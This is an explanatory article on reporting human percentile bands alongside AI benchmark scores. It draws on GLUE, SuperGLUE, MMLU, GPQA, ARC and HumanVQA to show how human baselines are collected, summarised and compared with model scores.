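# Human Percentile Bands as Reference Points for AI Performance on Reasoning Benchmarks

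## What does it mean to compare an AI model with human percentiles?

A human percentile band is a range of human test scores that researchers use as a reference point for an artificial intelligence (AI) model's score. They give the same test to the model and a group of people, rank the people by score, and see where the model would fall in the ranking. The band usually runs from the 5th percentile, the score that 5% of the people fall below, to the 95th, and the 50th percentile is the middle score. *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists human scores of 57.5%, 75.0% and 89.3% at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles beside the scores of AI models on picture puzzles. More often, researchers report only a single human score for a test, or none.

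### Benchmarks, accuracy and chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with an agreed way of scoring the answers so that researchers can compare systems. In *AI Model Evaluation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hu (2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do math. The researcher writes 1,000 items, each a multiplication of two three-digit numbers, and counts how many the model gets right. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The researcher could also measure how far the model's answers are from the correct ones on average. The choice of measure matters because a model that is always off by one would have an accuracy of zero but a tiny average error.

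A reasoning benchmark has items that test takers must work out rather than recall, such as logic puzzles or problems about rotating shapes. The distinction is not sharp, since even a logic puzzle requires some vocabulary. Scores also don't always reflect reasoning ability because, as Hu points out, a model can succeed through shortcuts or fail because of an incidental demand of the task.

Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so random guessing gets some answers right. The expected score from guessing, called the chance level, is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 20% with five. An accuracy of 60% is poor on a two-option test but fairly good on a five-option test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took items from ten benchmarks of questions about images. The benchmarks offered between two and five options, so the researchers could not pool the raw accuracies, and they cut every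 item down to two options. When they restored the original options on 192 items, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

Guessers' scores also vary around the chance level through luck. On 100 four-option items, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3 items. Most guessers would score between 16 and 34, so a score of 30, though above the chance average, is weak evidence of any ability.

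### Twenty people and one model

Imagine that 20 people each answer the same 100 four-option items. Their scores, from lowest to highest, are:

40, 48, 52, 55, 57, 60, 61, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75, 76, 78, 81, 83, 88, 94

These scores are the human baseline, the score or scores that people obtained on the benchmark. Their average is 68.

A percentile score is the score below which a given percentage of the group falls. Five percent of 20 people is one person, so any number above 40 and no higher than 48 can serve as the 5th percentile score. The midpoint of that gap is 44, and the same rule gives 69 for the 50th percentile, or median, and 91 for the 95th. (Statistical software offers several rules for such gaps, and in a group this small the choice can move the result by a few points.) The percentile band is the range between the low and high percentile scores. Here it runs from 44 to 91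 and contains 18 of the 20 people.

Now suppose a model takes the test and gets 62 items right. Seven of the 20 people scored lower, so the model's percentile rank is 35. A percentile rank is the percentage of a group of people who score below a given person or model. It is easy to confuse with a percentile score, which is the score that corresponds to a given percentage of the group. It is also easy to confuse with the percentage of items the model solved, which is 62% here.

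The percentile rank also depends on how ties are counted. A model with 64 correct answers would tie with one person. Counting only the people who scored lower gives a rank of 35. Another common convention also counts half of the tied people, which gives 37.5.

Equal gains in score can change a percentile rank by very different amounts. If the next version of the model gets 72 items right instead of 62, it passes five more people and its rank rises from 35 to 60. But a model that improves from 28 to 38 stays at a rank of zero, even though 28 could easily be luck and 38 almost certainly is not. Similarly, scores of 95 and 100 both have a rank of 100. Percentile ranks are therefore much more informative within the range of human scores than outside it.

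These 20 people stand in for a reference population, the group that the researchers want the percentiles to describe, such as all adults in a country, university students, or working chemists. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* uses a separate term, "user norms", for statistics from people who do not represent any well-defined population, such as volunteers who chose to take a test. If the 20 people had simply answered an advertisement, the rank of 35 would be true of them, but it would be hard to know whether it was true of any larger group.

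Even with a well-defined population, repeating the test would give somewhat different numbers. Testing another 20 people from the same population would produce different percentile scores because of sampling error, the uncertainty from testing only some of the population. The person who got 60 might also get 56 on another 100 items of the same kind because of measurement noise, the variation in one person's score that comes from answering a limited number of items.

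### Scoring against people and scoring against a standard

Psychologists and educators have long distinguished two ways to interpret a test score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares the test taker with the distribution of scores in a reference population. In an IQ test, for example, the number of correct answers means little to the test taker, so the tester converts it into a position relative to other people, on a scale whose average is set at 100. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares the test taker with a defined body of skill or knowledge. In a driving test, the examiner checks whether the candidate can do certain things on the road, regardless of how well others drove, so every candidate can pass. Criterion-referenced tests often have a cut score, a point on the scale that separates, for instance, a pass from a fail.

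A raw benchmark score is closer to the driving test. A model that got 62 out of 100 items right would have got the same score if no human had ever seen the benchmark. However, a benchmark usually has no pass mark, and the standard it sets is only as clear as its items. If the developers deliberately picked hard items, someone who does not know them cannot tell whether 62% is impressive.

A percentile rank, like an IQ score, measures performance relative to other people. This helps account for difficulty, because hard items lower people's scores as well as the model's. If similar people took two benchmarks, a model might score 62% on one and 80% on the other but be at the 35th percentile on both. However, the rank also depends on who took the test. If 20 stronger test takers replaced the original 20, the model's rank would fall even though its answers were exactly the same. A high rank also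 doesn't guarantee that the model can do the task well, because a mediocre score would be enough to earn one if nearly all the people were guessing.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from fixed scales that describe how much of each ability an item requires. These scales have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to compare the number of digits someone can remember with their skill at monitoring their own thinking. The researchers therefore tie each level to the share of the world's population that would solve an item. If that share is *p*, the item's level is −log_B(*p*), where B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. The logarithm distinguishes between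 rare feats that percentiles compress into the last point or so before 100. The main weakness is the estimate of *p*, because nobody has tested the world's population. The researchers use a language model to extrapolate from the people tested in existing studies.

### The single human line

AI researchers mostly got used to comparing models with a single number for "human performance" rather than with percentiles, in large part because of two language benchmarks. One of them, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combined nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by their average score. Its only human test subjects were six researchers, who labelled 50 sentence pairs from a separate diagnostic set.

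Nangia and Bowman (2019) added the human baseline a year later in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice items per task, and then collected five workers' answers to each of 500 test items per task (145 for one small task). They took the majority answer for most tasks, which gave an overall human score of 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 in late May 2019, and by early July a model had reached 88.4.

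Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, responded with a harder benchmark. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but that were beyond the systems of the day. Their chart of progress on the older benchmark, GLUE, showed every system's score relative to human performance, which they set to 1.0. On SuperGLUE, they estimated human performance at 89.8, against 71.5 for the best model they tested. A model soon passed this estimate too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put Microsoft's DeBERTa model at 90.3, but cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. By then, according to Raji, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, the field was treating the two benchmarks as general markers of progress. When Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's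 the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked at the leaderboards, "humans" appeared as a single entry on each, in 8th place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE.

But who scored 87.1? No individual worker did, since the figure rests largely on majority votes. Suppose five people each get 80% of two-option items right and make their mistakes independently. At least three of them will be right on about 94% of the items:

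10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Real people tend to miss the same items, so the actual gain from voting is smaller. Still, a score like this describes a group. It is a kind of panel score, meaning the share of items that at least one member, or some set number of members, solved.

Nangia and Bowman also have reason to call their figure conservative. In earlier research, the majority vote of linguistics PhD students scored 4.9 points higher on judging whether sentences are grammatical. So the figure may be too high for a typical crowd worker and too low for a specialist. SuperGLUE's 89.8 is even harder to interpret. Declerck and colleagues found that most of its tasks used majority votes, but one task, on word meanings, used an average of individual scores between 79% and 82%.

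Even a clean average of individual scores doesn't show how many people scored above or below the model. In the invented group, a model with 69 correct answers beats the human average of 68, but half of the people did better. If all 20 people had scored between 66 and 68, the model would have beaten all of them. Romero and colleagues object to comparisons with a "human" average partly because it hides the variation among people.

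*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to justify the human statistic they choose only when it is neither the mean nor the same measure used for the model. Many developers leave out more basic information. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images and found that about half had no human score, while another 27.7% gave one without the number of people it was based on.

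One exception is *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen and Watts, 2025), which treated each model as one more respondent in a survey of common sense. Most of the models scored below the human median. Another, Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026), proposes placing every AI system within the distribution of human performance for each of a list of mental abilities.

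A percentile band is a compact version of the same idea. It shows whether a model scores above nearly everyone (like a score of 95 in the invented group), near the middle (like 69), or below nearly everyone (like 38).

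## How do benchmark papers measure human performance?

A percentile band requires individual scores, so researchers first have to give the benchmark to a group of people. Many skip this step, although *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes a stated human performance level among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark. Researchers who do test people choose whom to test and how, and each choice can change the human score.

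### The steps of a baseline study

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually large baseline study in detail. The study used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC has 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles. The researchers recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

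Because 800 puzzles are too many for one person, most people got five chosen at random. About 10 to 12 people attempted each puzzle, which is enough for a decent estimate of the average score on the whole set. But the design is poor for estimating percentiles, because someone who attempts five puzzles can only score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. On the training puzzles, 8.6% of people solved none of theirs and 40.1% solved all of them, so the 5th percentile score would be 0% and the 95th would be 100%. For useful percentiles, each person needs to answer many items, preferably the same ones, since otherwise some people get an easier set than others.

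Measuring human performance takes a lot of people's time. Participants in *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of the cognitive abilities of language models, faced up to five hours of questions, with a recommended break every 60 to 90 minutes. To save time, benchmark papers often give people a small sample of the items but give models all of them. Declerck and colleagues found that people answered only 100 items for most tasks in the SuperGLUE language benchmark. For one task, that was 3% of the test set. A random sample mostly adds noise, but it also means that the human and model scores come from different sets of items. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend giving people and models the same items or, where that is impossible, items matched as closely as possible.

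Before the real puzzles, the ARC participants watched animated instructions, solved an easy puzzle and passed a quiz on the rules, which they could retake as often as they liked. Without this preparation, someone confused by the buttons could fail a puzzle they were able to solve. They then had three attempts at each puzzle, with no per-puzzle time limit. Researchers must also decide which tools to allow. The *AwarenessBench* participants could use pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots.

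The ARC participants earned $10, plus a $1 bonus if they solved a randomly selected puzzle and described the solution adequately. Pay doesn't guarantee attention, so many researchers also check for it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which uses the same kind of puzzles, mixed three very easy ones into each person's set, used them to decide whom to exclude, and left those three puzzles out of the results.

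It is sensible to exclude people who click at random, but leaving out those who are bad at the task changes whose performance the baseline describes. For six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median during practice. These samples cannot give the 5th percentile of crowd workers, because roughly the lower half never took the test.

Online participants may also hand the questions to an AI model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using language models, compared with 8% on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concludes that such submissions are rare, although they are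 routinely approved. Even a low rate could distort the top of a percentile band. If 8% of participants paste in answers from a model that outscores everyone else, the 95th percentile score is the model's score.

In the ARC study, 242 of the 946 people assigned evaluation puzzles quit before finishing. If the people who left were mostly struggling, the remaining scores are too high. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the average with the missing puzzles counted first as failures and then as successes, which gave 55.9% and 68.9%, compared with the observed 64.2%. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range shows how much the dropouts could affect the average.

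Human scores depend on an answer key that people may have good reason to reject. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 paid participants items from nine existing benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. On average, participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the chance level of 50%. For one remark that the key labels "unsupportive", their average rating was 69 out of 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model could outscore people on such items by learning the habits of whoever wrote the key. This is less of a problem for puzzles with a provable answer.

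Finally, researchers have to choose how to summarise the answers. The average human score on ARC's evaluation puzzles was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person on a panel of around ten. A model could score far above the human average and still far below the panel.

### Where the people come from

Unpaid volunteers are the cheapest option. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on interpreting data that change over time, invited university students through academic networks to answer 10 to 14 questions at a time without outside tools. The VisualPuzzles percentiles also come from volunteers. Students who agree to take a reasoning test for free are probably better at such tests than the average adult.

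Paid crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers and usually more varied, but they have less reason to try hard than someone sitting an exam, and few have the specialist knowledge that some benchmarks require. Domain experts have that knowledge but are scarce and expensive, so expert baselines tend to be small. *AwarenessBench* has three separate groups of 12: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers with a degree, who received $70 each. (Which group is the right one depends on the claim that the researchers want to make.)

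Researchers sometimes test themselves or their colleagues, as when six researchers labelled sentence pairs for GLUE. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team because they already have ideas about how to do the task. They also criticise a claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator. One person's results provide no distribution, so they could reflect that person's particular strengths rather than human ability in general.

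Official exam statistics are attractive because they cover many people who prepared for the test and were motivated to do well. However, they are available only for benchmarks that use existing exams, and researchers cannot control the test conditions.

### The upper percentile inside MMLU's "expert" score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used both crowd workers and exam statistics. The benchmark (MMLU) has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exams. Mechanical Turk workers without specialist training scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated "expert-level" accuracy at 89.8%.

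"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, but it did not test a group of experts to get this figure. For subjects drawn from real exams, it uses the accuracy of a test taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for medical licensing. Where no such figure was available, it uses what it calls "an educated guess". The "expert" score therefore combines the results of high-scoring exam candidates with guesses. A typical candidate would score lower, but the estimate does not show by how much.

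The estimate is also probably higher than the 95th percentile of any real group that took the whole benchmark. A doctor at the 95th percentile in medicine is unlikely to be at the 95th percentile in both law and physics. If the same people took the tests in all 57 subjects, the person with the 95th-percentile overall score would almost certainly have some weak subjects.

The largest version of GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, scored 43.9%, about 9 points above the crowd workers' 34.5% and 46 below the expert estimate of 89.8%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) listed a score of 88.0% for a later model, GPT-4o. The expert estimate was based on candidates who had outscored 95% of the others, so a score just below it does not mean that GPT-4o was slightly worse than a typical expert.

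### Experts and skilled non-experts on GPQA

GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote them to be "Google-proof", so that a capable outsider could not simply look up the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that the experts identified in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. A model that scored 50% would be well above the outsiders and well below the experts.

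AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The answers used to select these questions are a bad baseline for the subset, because some of the experts' correct answers were lucky and some of the non-experts' wrong answers were unlucky. Reusing those answers makes the gap between the two groups look larger than it would be if new people answered the same questions.

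OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions in 2024. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts their score at just under 70%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's o1 model. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Diamond with the 65% and 34% figures, which belong to the full set, while the UK government's *GPQA* evaluation page gives an expert baseline of 69.7%. The UK page also lists a December 2025 run of GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, which is just above the 65% expert figure but below the 69.7% one. The choice of baseline no longer makes much difference for the strongest models. The same page lists Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

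The order of the answer options can distort a human baseline. The GPQA Diamond source file always lists the correct answer as option 1, and the interface used in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept that order. Participants chose option 1 on 38.2% of the GPQA questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets with shuffled options. The researchers treat the difference as evidence that people favored the first position. But because option 1 was always correct, 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, and there is no way to tell how much of it came from knowing science and how much from noticing the pattern.

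### The HumanVQA audit and experiment

Benchmark papers rarely describe the conditions in which people were tested. Kang and colleagues published an audit of 101 image-question benchmarks in November 2026, using a language model to find the relevant passages and then checking every entry by hand. Of these entries, 49 report a human baseline and 47 give a numeric score, which is above 70% in 40 cases. Only one states a time constraint for the participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but other researchers can't reconstruct them from the papers.

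The HumanVQA experiment tested how much these missing details matter. It used 96 two-option items from each of its ten benchmarks. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, at $14 an hour, and another 20 in person, and each person answered 240 items. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. The researchers rotated the items so that different people saw the same item under different conditions. Online participants adjusted a box on the screen until it matched a credit card, so that the images would be the same size on every monitor.

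A further 33 people answered 192 of the items with their original options. The accuracies below are for the online participants.

| Condition | Image shown for | Question shown | Accuracy, 960 items with two options | Accuracy, 192 items with original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before and after | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% | 51.0% |
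| Guided search | As long as wanted | Before and after | 81.0% | 57.8% |

Viewing time mattered most. When the question came after the image, unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Reading the question first added another 5.2 points with unlimited viewing, but only 1.8 when the image was shown briefly, presumably because people had no time to look for what they needed. On the RealWorldQA benchmark, people scored 24 points higher when they read the question first and had unlimited time than when they only glimpsed the image. Enlarging the images from 2.5 to 6.7 inches wide added only 2.7 points overall.

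Kang and colleagues also tested 20 models on the same items. Thirteen scored higher than people who had just a glimpse, but only six scored higher than people in guided search. The other seven were above or below "human performance" depending on the viewing condition.

Three of the ten benchmarks had a single published human accuracy score. For Winoground it was 89.5%, close to the 87.5% in guided search. For MMVP it was 95.7%, compared with 82.5% in guided search, and for V\*, which asks about small details in large images, it was 98.95%, compared with 60.6%. These comparisons are rough because the published scores cover all the items in their original formats. Participants in HumanVQA also could not zoom in, so they may have been unable to see some details even in guided search. The 60.6% on V\* is therefore better read as a score for people looking at a fixed-size picture than as a limit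 on human ability.

### When people and models take different tests

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human condition because, of their four conditions, it best matches how researchers test models. They also recommend using the same options and scoring for people and models, and allowing zoom when the answer depends on fine detail. But people and models differ enough that some mismatches are hard to avoid, and these don't all favour the same side.

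Time limits and long sessions favour the model, because it doesn't get tired and developers can often raise its score by letting it compute for longer, as OpenAI found with o1. Tasks that strain memory also favour the model. In an experiment on learning new categories of objects from one example, Cowley and colleagues showed people blurry reminders of earlier images because an algorithm could store those images perfectly. They also used computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, because people's knowledge of ordinary objects would have favoured them over an algorithm trained on far less.

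Practice examples give an advantage to whoever gets them, human or model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to five worked examples before each MMLU question, and it scored 43.9% with them and about 37.7% without. Comparing it with humans who saw no examples would have given the model an advantage of roughly 6 points. Humans can also have the advantage, as when the SuperGLUE workers completed 30 practice items per task before the scored ones.

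The number of attempts can matter even more. In the ARC study, people solved 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. The best AI system in the comparison solved 42.0% within two attempts, which is about 6 points below people's first-attempt score but about 18 points below their score with the same number of attempts.

Models can use far more attempts than people. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult high-school mathematics exam with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. A version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, which placed it at the 49th percentile.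 With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal. Only the 213-point score gives a fair percentile rank, because no contestant was allowed 10,000 submissions.

Access to tools helps the people or models that have it, though not always by much. Non-experts on GPQA scored only 34% with full access to the web, but it is hard to know how much the web helped them without a similar group that worked offline. A calculator would make more difference on calculation problems, so banning calculators only for people would favour a model that could run code.

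Poor motivation lowers human scores, which favours the model. For biology and chemistry tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they elicited human performance. Declerck and colleagues found that pay for the SuperGLUE baselines ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with some rates undisclosed. They suggest that the lowest rate helps explain why models beat people by a large margin on one reading task. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pay. The gap between MMLU's two human figures, 34.5% and 89.8%, may also partly reflect effort rather than knowledge, because crowd workers lose little by guessing, while candidates for a medical licence have a career at stake.

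## Why report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles instead of one average?

Most researchers who have everyone's score report only the average. Adding percentiles is useful because an average doesn't show how much people differ, a few very low scores can pull it down, and readers can't work out from it what share of the people a model outscored.

### Two groups with the same average

Suppose two groups of 20 people take the same 100-item test. In the first group, the scores are close together:

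68, 70, 71, 72, 73, 73, 74, 74, 75, 75, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77, 77, 78, 79, 80, 82

In the second, they are spread out:

45, 50, 54, 58, 62, 64, 68, 71, 74, 76, 79, 81, 83, 85, 87, 89, 91, 93, 94, 96

Both groups average 75, so a model that scores 65 is 10 points below the human average in either case. But everyone in the narrow group scored higher than the model, while six of the 20 people in the wide group scored lower.

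| Group | Average | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | Percentile rank of a model scoring 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 75 | 69 | 75 | 81 | 0 |
| Wide | 75 | 47.5 | 77.5 | 95 | 30 |

The same thing happens above the average. A model that scored 85 would beat everyone in the narrow group but only 13 of the 20 people in the wide one.

These groups are fairly ordinary, and more extreme cases are possible. If 69 out of 100 people score 64 and the other 31 score about 99.5, the average is still 75, but a model that scores 65 outscores 69% of them. If all 100 people had scored 75, the model would have outscored none of them. A model 10 points below the human average could therefore have any percentile rank from 0 to 69. Real scores are rarely this lopsided, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether they are.

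A few very low scores can also make an average misleading. Suppose that two of the people who scored 75 in the narrow group had instead lost interest, guessed and scored 25 each. The average would fall from 75 to 70, but the median would fall only to 74.5. A model that scored 71 would be above the human average despite outscoring only four people, two of whom had guessed. Very high scores can pull an average up in the same way, but on a test where most people do well, scores can fall much further below the typical score than they can rise above it.

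A few careless participants have little effect on the median but can greatly lower the 5th percentile. In this example, it would fall from 69 to 25, much further than the average fell. Researchers who report percentiles still need to check whether people were trying.

### What the average does better

For some questions, the average is the right number. If an office assigns 10,000 forms to its staff at random, the number they process correctly depends on their average accuracy. The median could be misleading, because the mistakes of the worst workers count as much as anyone else's. Someone deciding whether to give the forms to a model would want to compare its average accuracy with the staff's.

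An average also takes less data to estimate. Researchers can pool a handful of answers from each person, as in the ARC study, but that is too few answers per person for useful percentiles. When only a few dozen people take the test, the 5th and 95th percentiles are much less certain than the average.

None of this is a reason to leave the percentiles out, because researchers who have tested each person on enough items can report them with the average in one line of a table. The disagreement is about whether the longer tests and larger groups that percentiles require are worth paying for, which depends on how close the model's score is to the human scores.

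### Why not use the lowest and highest scores?

The simplest way to show spread is to give the lowest and highest scores. The trouble is that each depends on a single person, and the range between them tends to widen as researchers test more people. Suppose that scores in a large population follow a bell curve with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 7. The lowest and highest scores in a random group would be, on average:

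| People tested | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 83 |
| 20 | 62 | 88 |
| 100 | 57 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 98 |

A model that scored 60 would usually be below the human range in a study of 20 people and inside it in a study of 100, even though the model and the population are the same. The population's 5th and 95th percentile scores are about 63 and 87 however many people the researchers test. Testing more people makes the estimates of these percentiles more accurate but doesn't systematically push them apart.

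If researchers choose *n* people at random, the lowest scorer is on average at the 100/(*n* + 1) percentile of the population. On average, the lowest of 20 people is therefore near the 5th percentile, while the lowest of three is at the 25th.

This matters for MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, which reports scores of 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6% for its worst, medium and best human experts. Only three students answered the questions in each subject, so the "worst" expert is probably closer to the 25th percentile of such students than to the 5th, and the "best" closer to the 75th than to the 95th.

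BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, reports the average and best human rater scores. As with MMLU's expert estimate, averaging the best scores across tasks can produce a score that no single rater achieved. The average and best scores also leave out the lower half of the distribution, where a model would first outscore some of the raters.

A best score can also come from someone who took the test under different conditions from everyone else. *MANBench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 575 people in China on a benchmark of 1,314 questions that combine text and images. It reports a human average of 62.26%, a best human score of 90.87%, and 59.97% for the best model, OpenAI's o1. The best human score came from one of five university students in an earlier pilot study, who was not among the 575. This student was 21, had a background in mathematics and computer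 science, had taken part in programming competitions, and had the highest grades in the class.

This student spent 14.3 hours on the test and answered 1,021 questions, or 77.7% of the total. The student's score covers only those questions, while the models had to answer every question on the test. On the puzzles, for example, the student scored 86.4% by getting 70 right out of 81 attempted, but the benchmark has 163 puzzles. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, the student's overall score would be about 71%.

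Zhou and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say the student doesn't represent the highest level of human ability, but they had better data for an upper reference point. They split the benchmark into ten parts of about 131 questions each and gave the parts to the 575 participants, which works out to more than 50 people per part. That is enough to estimate a rough 95th percentile for each part, though they would have needed a rule for skipped questions.

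### Why 5 and 95?

The choice of the 5th and 95th percentiles is a convention. Nothing special happens to a model when it passes the 95th percentile, and researchers could also use the 10th and 90th, or the 25th and 75th (the quartiles). Percentiles further from the middle describe more unusual people but require larger groups to estimate. The 5th and 95th are a compromise. The range between them covers 90% of the population, and one unusual person affects them less than it affects the lowest and highest scores, at least when the group is much larger than 20.

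A convention is useful mainly because it makes benchmarks easier to compare. It also stops researchers from choosing the percentile that makes their model look best, such as reporting the 80th because the model is at the 81st.

A band from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains the middle 90% of people. A band containing the middle 95% would run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. The two are easy to mix up because researchers also often draw 95% confidence intervals around human scores.

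### A percentile band is not a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval for the average is a range that shows how precisely a study has measured the average. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average of the population. For a reasonably large group, the interval is approximately

average ± 1.96 × *s*/√*n*

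where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual scores and *n* is the number of people. Because of the √*n*, testing four times as many people makes the interval half as wide. With enough people, it shrinks almost to a point. A percentile band doesn't shrink in this way, because testing more people doesn't make them more alike.

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*. They tested people and models on *nazonazo*, Japanese children's riddles that depend on puns, numbers that sound like words, or taking written characters apart. In the human study, 126 people each answered 20 riddles from a set of 120. The average was 52.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46.6% to 59.2%.

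Most models did far worse. Those without a separate reasoning stage averaged 7.6% and reasoning models averaged 17.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the exception, with a score inside the human interval. Because they did not test the difference statistically, Mizumoto and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that GPT-5 and people are equally good.

GPT-5's position inside the shaded human range on the chart shows that it is close to the human average. It may well perform within the normal range for individuals too, but the shaded range isn't evidence of that. If the researchers had tested 504 people and found the same average and spread, the shaded range would have run from about 49.8% to 56.0%, and GPT-5 might have been outside it, even though its standing among individuals would have been the same.

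The individual scores in this study varied enormously. If the researchers calculated the interval in the usual way from the 126 scores, the formula can be run backwards to find the standard deviation:

*s* ≈ 6.3 × √126 / 1.96 ≈ 36 points

That is more than twice the standard deviation of about 15 for the wide group above. The individual scores have two peaks, at 0 and 20 riddles out of 20. A percentile band would probably run from near 0% to near 100%, while the confidence interval is less than 13 points wide.

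The two peaks also mean that the average describes few of the participants. Many got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so solving about half the riddles was unusual. A reasoning model that solved 17.6% of the riddles was 35 points below the human average but did better than everyone in the peak at zero. Some of those people may not have been trying, or may not have understood what kind of answer the riddles required. Readers can't tell from the average why this group scored so low, or even that it exists.

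Three percentiles would not fully describe these scores either. A 5th percentile of 0%, a median near 50% and a 95th percentile of 100% could come from two separate clusters or from evenly spread scores. In a case like this, a chart of all the scores is much better than any short list of numbers. If there is only room for three numbers, the percentiles at least show that people's scores differed widely.

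### Standard deviations and skewed scores

Another option is to report the average with a standard deviation. For scores that follow a bell curve, this gives the same information as percentiles, since the 5th and 95th are about 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average. Benchmark scores often don't follow a bell curve, partly because nobody can score above 100%. In the wide group described earlier, a score two standard deviations above the average would be 105%.

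Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) ran into this problem in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They used an experiment in which people learn an invented word, such as "wudsy", by guessing which objects it applies to and then seeing the right answers. The word might mean "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". The experiment tested 112 such rules, with about 22 people per rule, and the researchers gave text versions of the same objects to ten language models.

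Their first test of human-level performance was whether a model scored above the human average minus one standard deviation. On the last quarter of the objects, when people had seen plenty of examples, human accuracy averaged 83.5% across all the rules, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the threshold was about 82.0%. Google's Gemma-7b passed with 84.0%, while GPT-4 just missed with 81.3%.

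Loo and colleagues caution that this bar can be easy to pass because human scores on many of the rules are negatively skewed, meaning that a minority of people did much worse than the rest. Those low scores pull the average below the median, so a model can pass and still do worse than most people.

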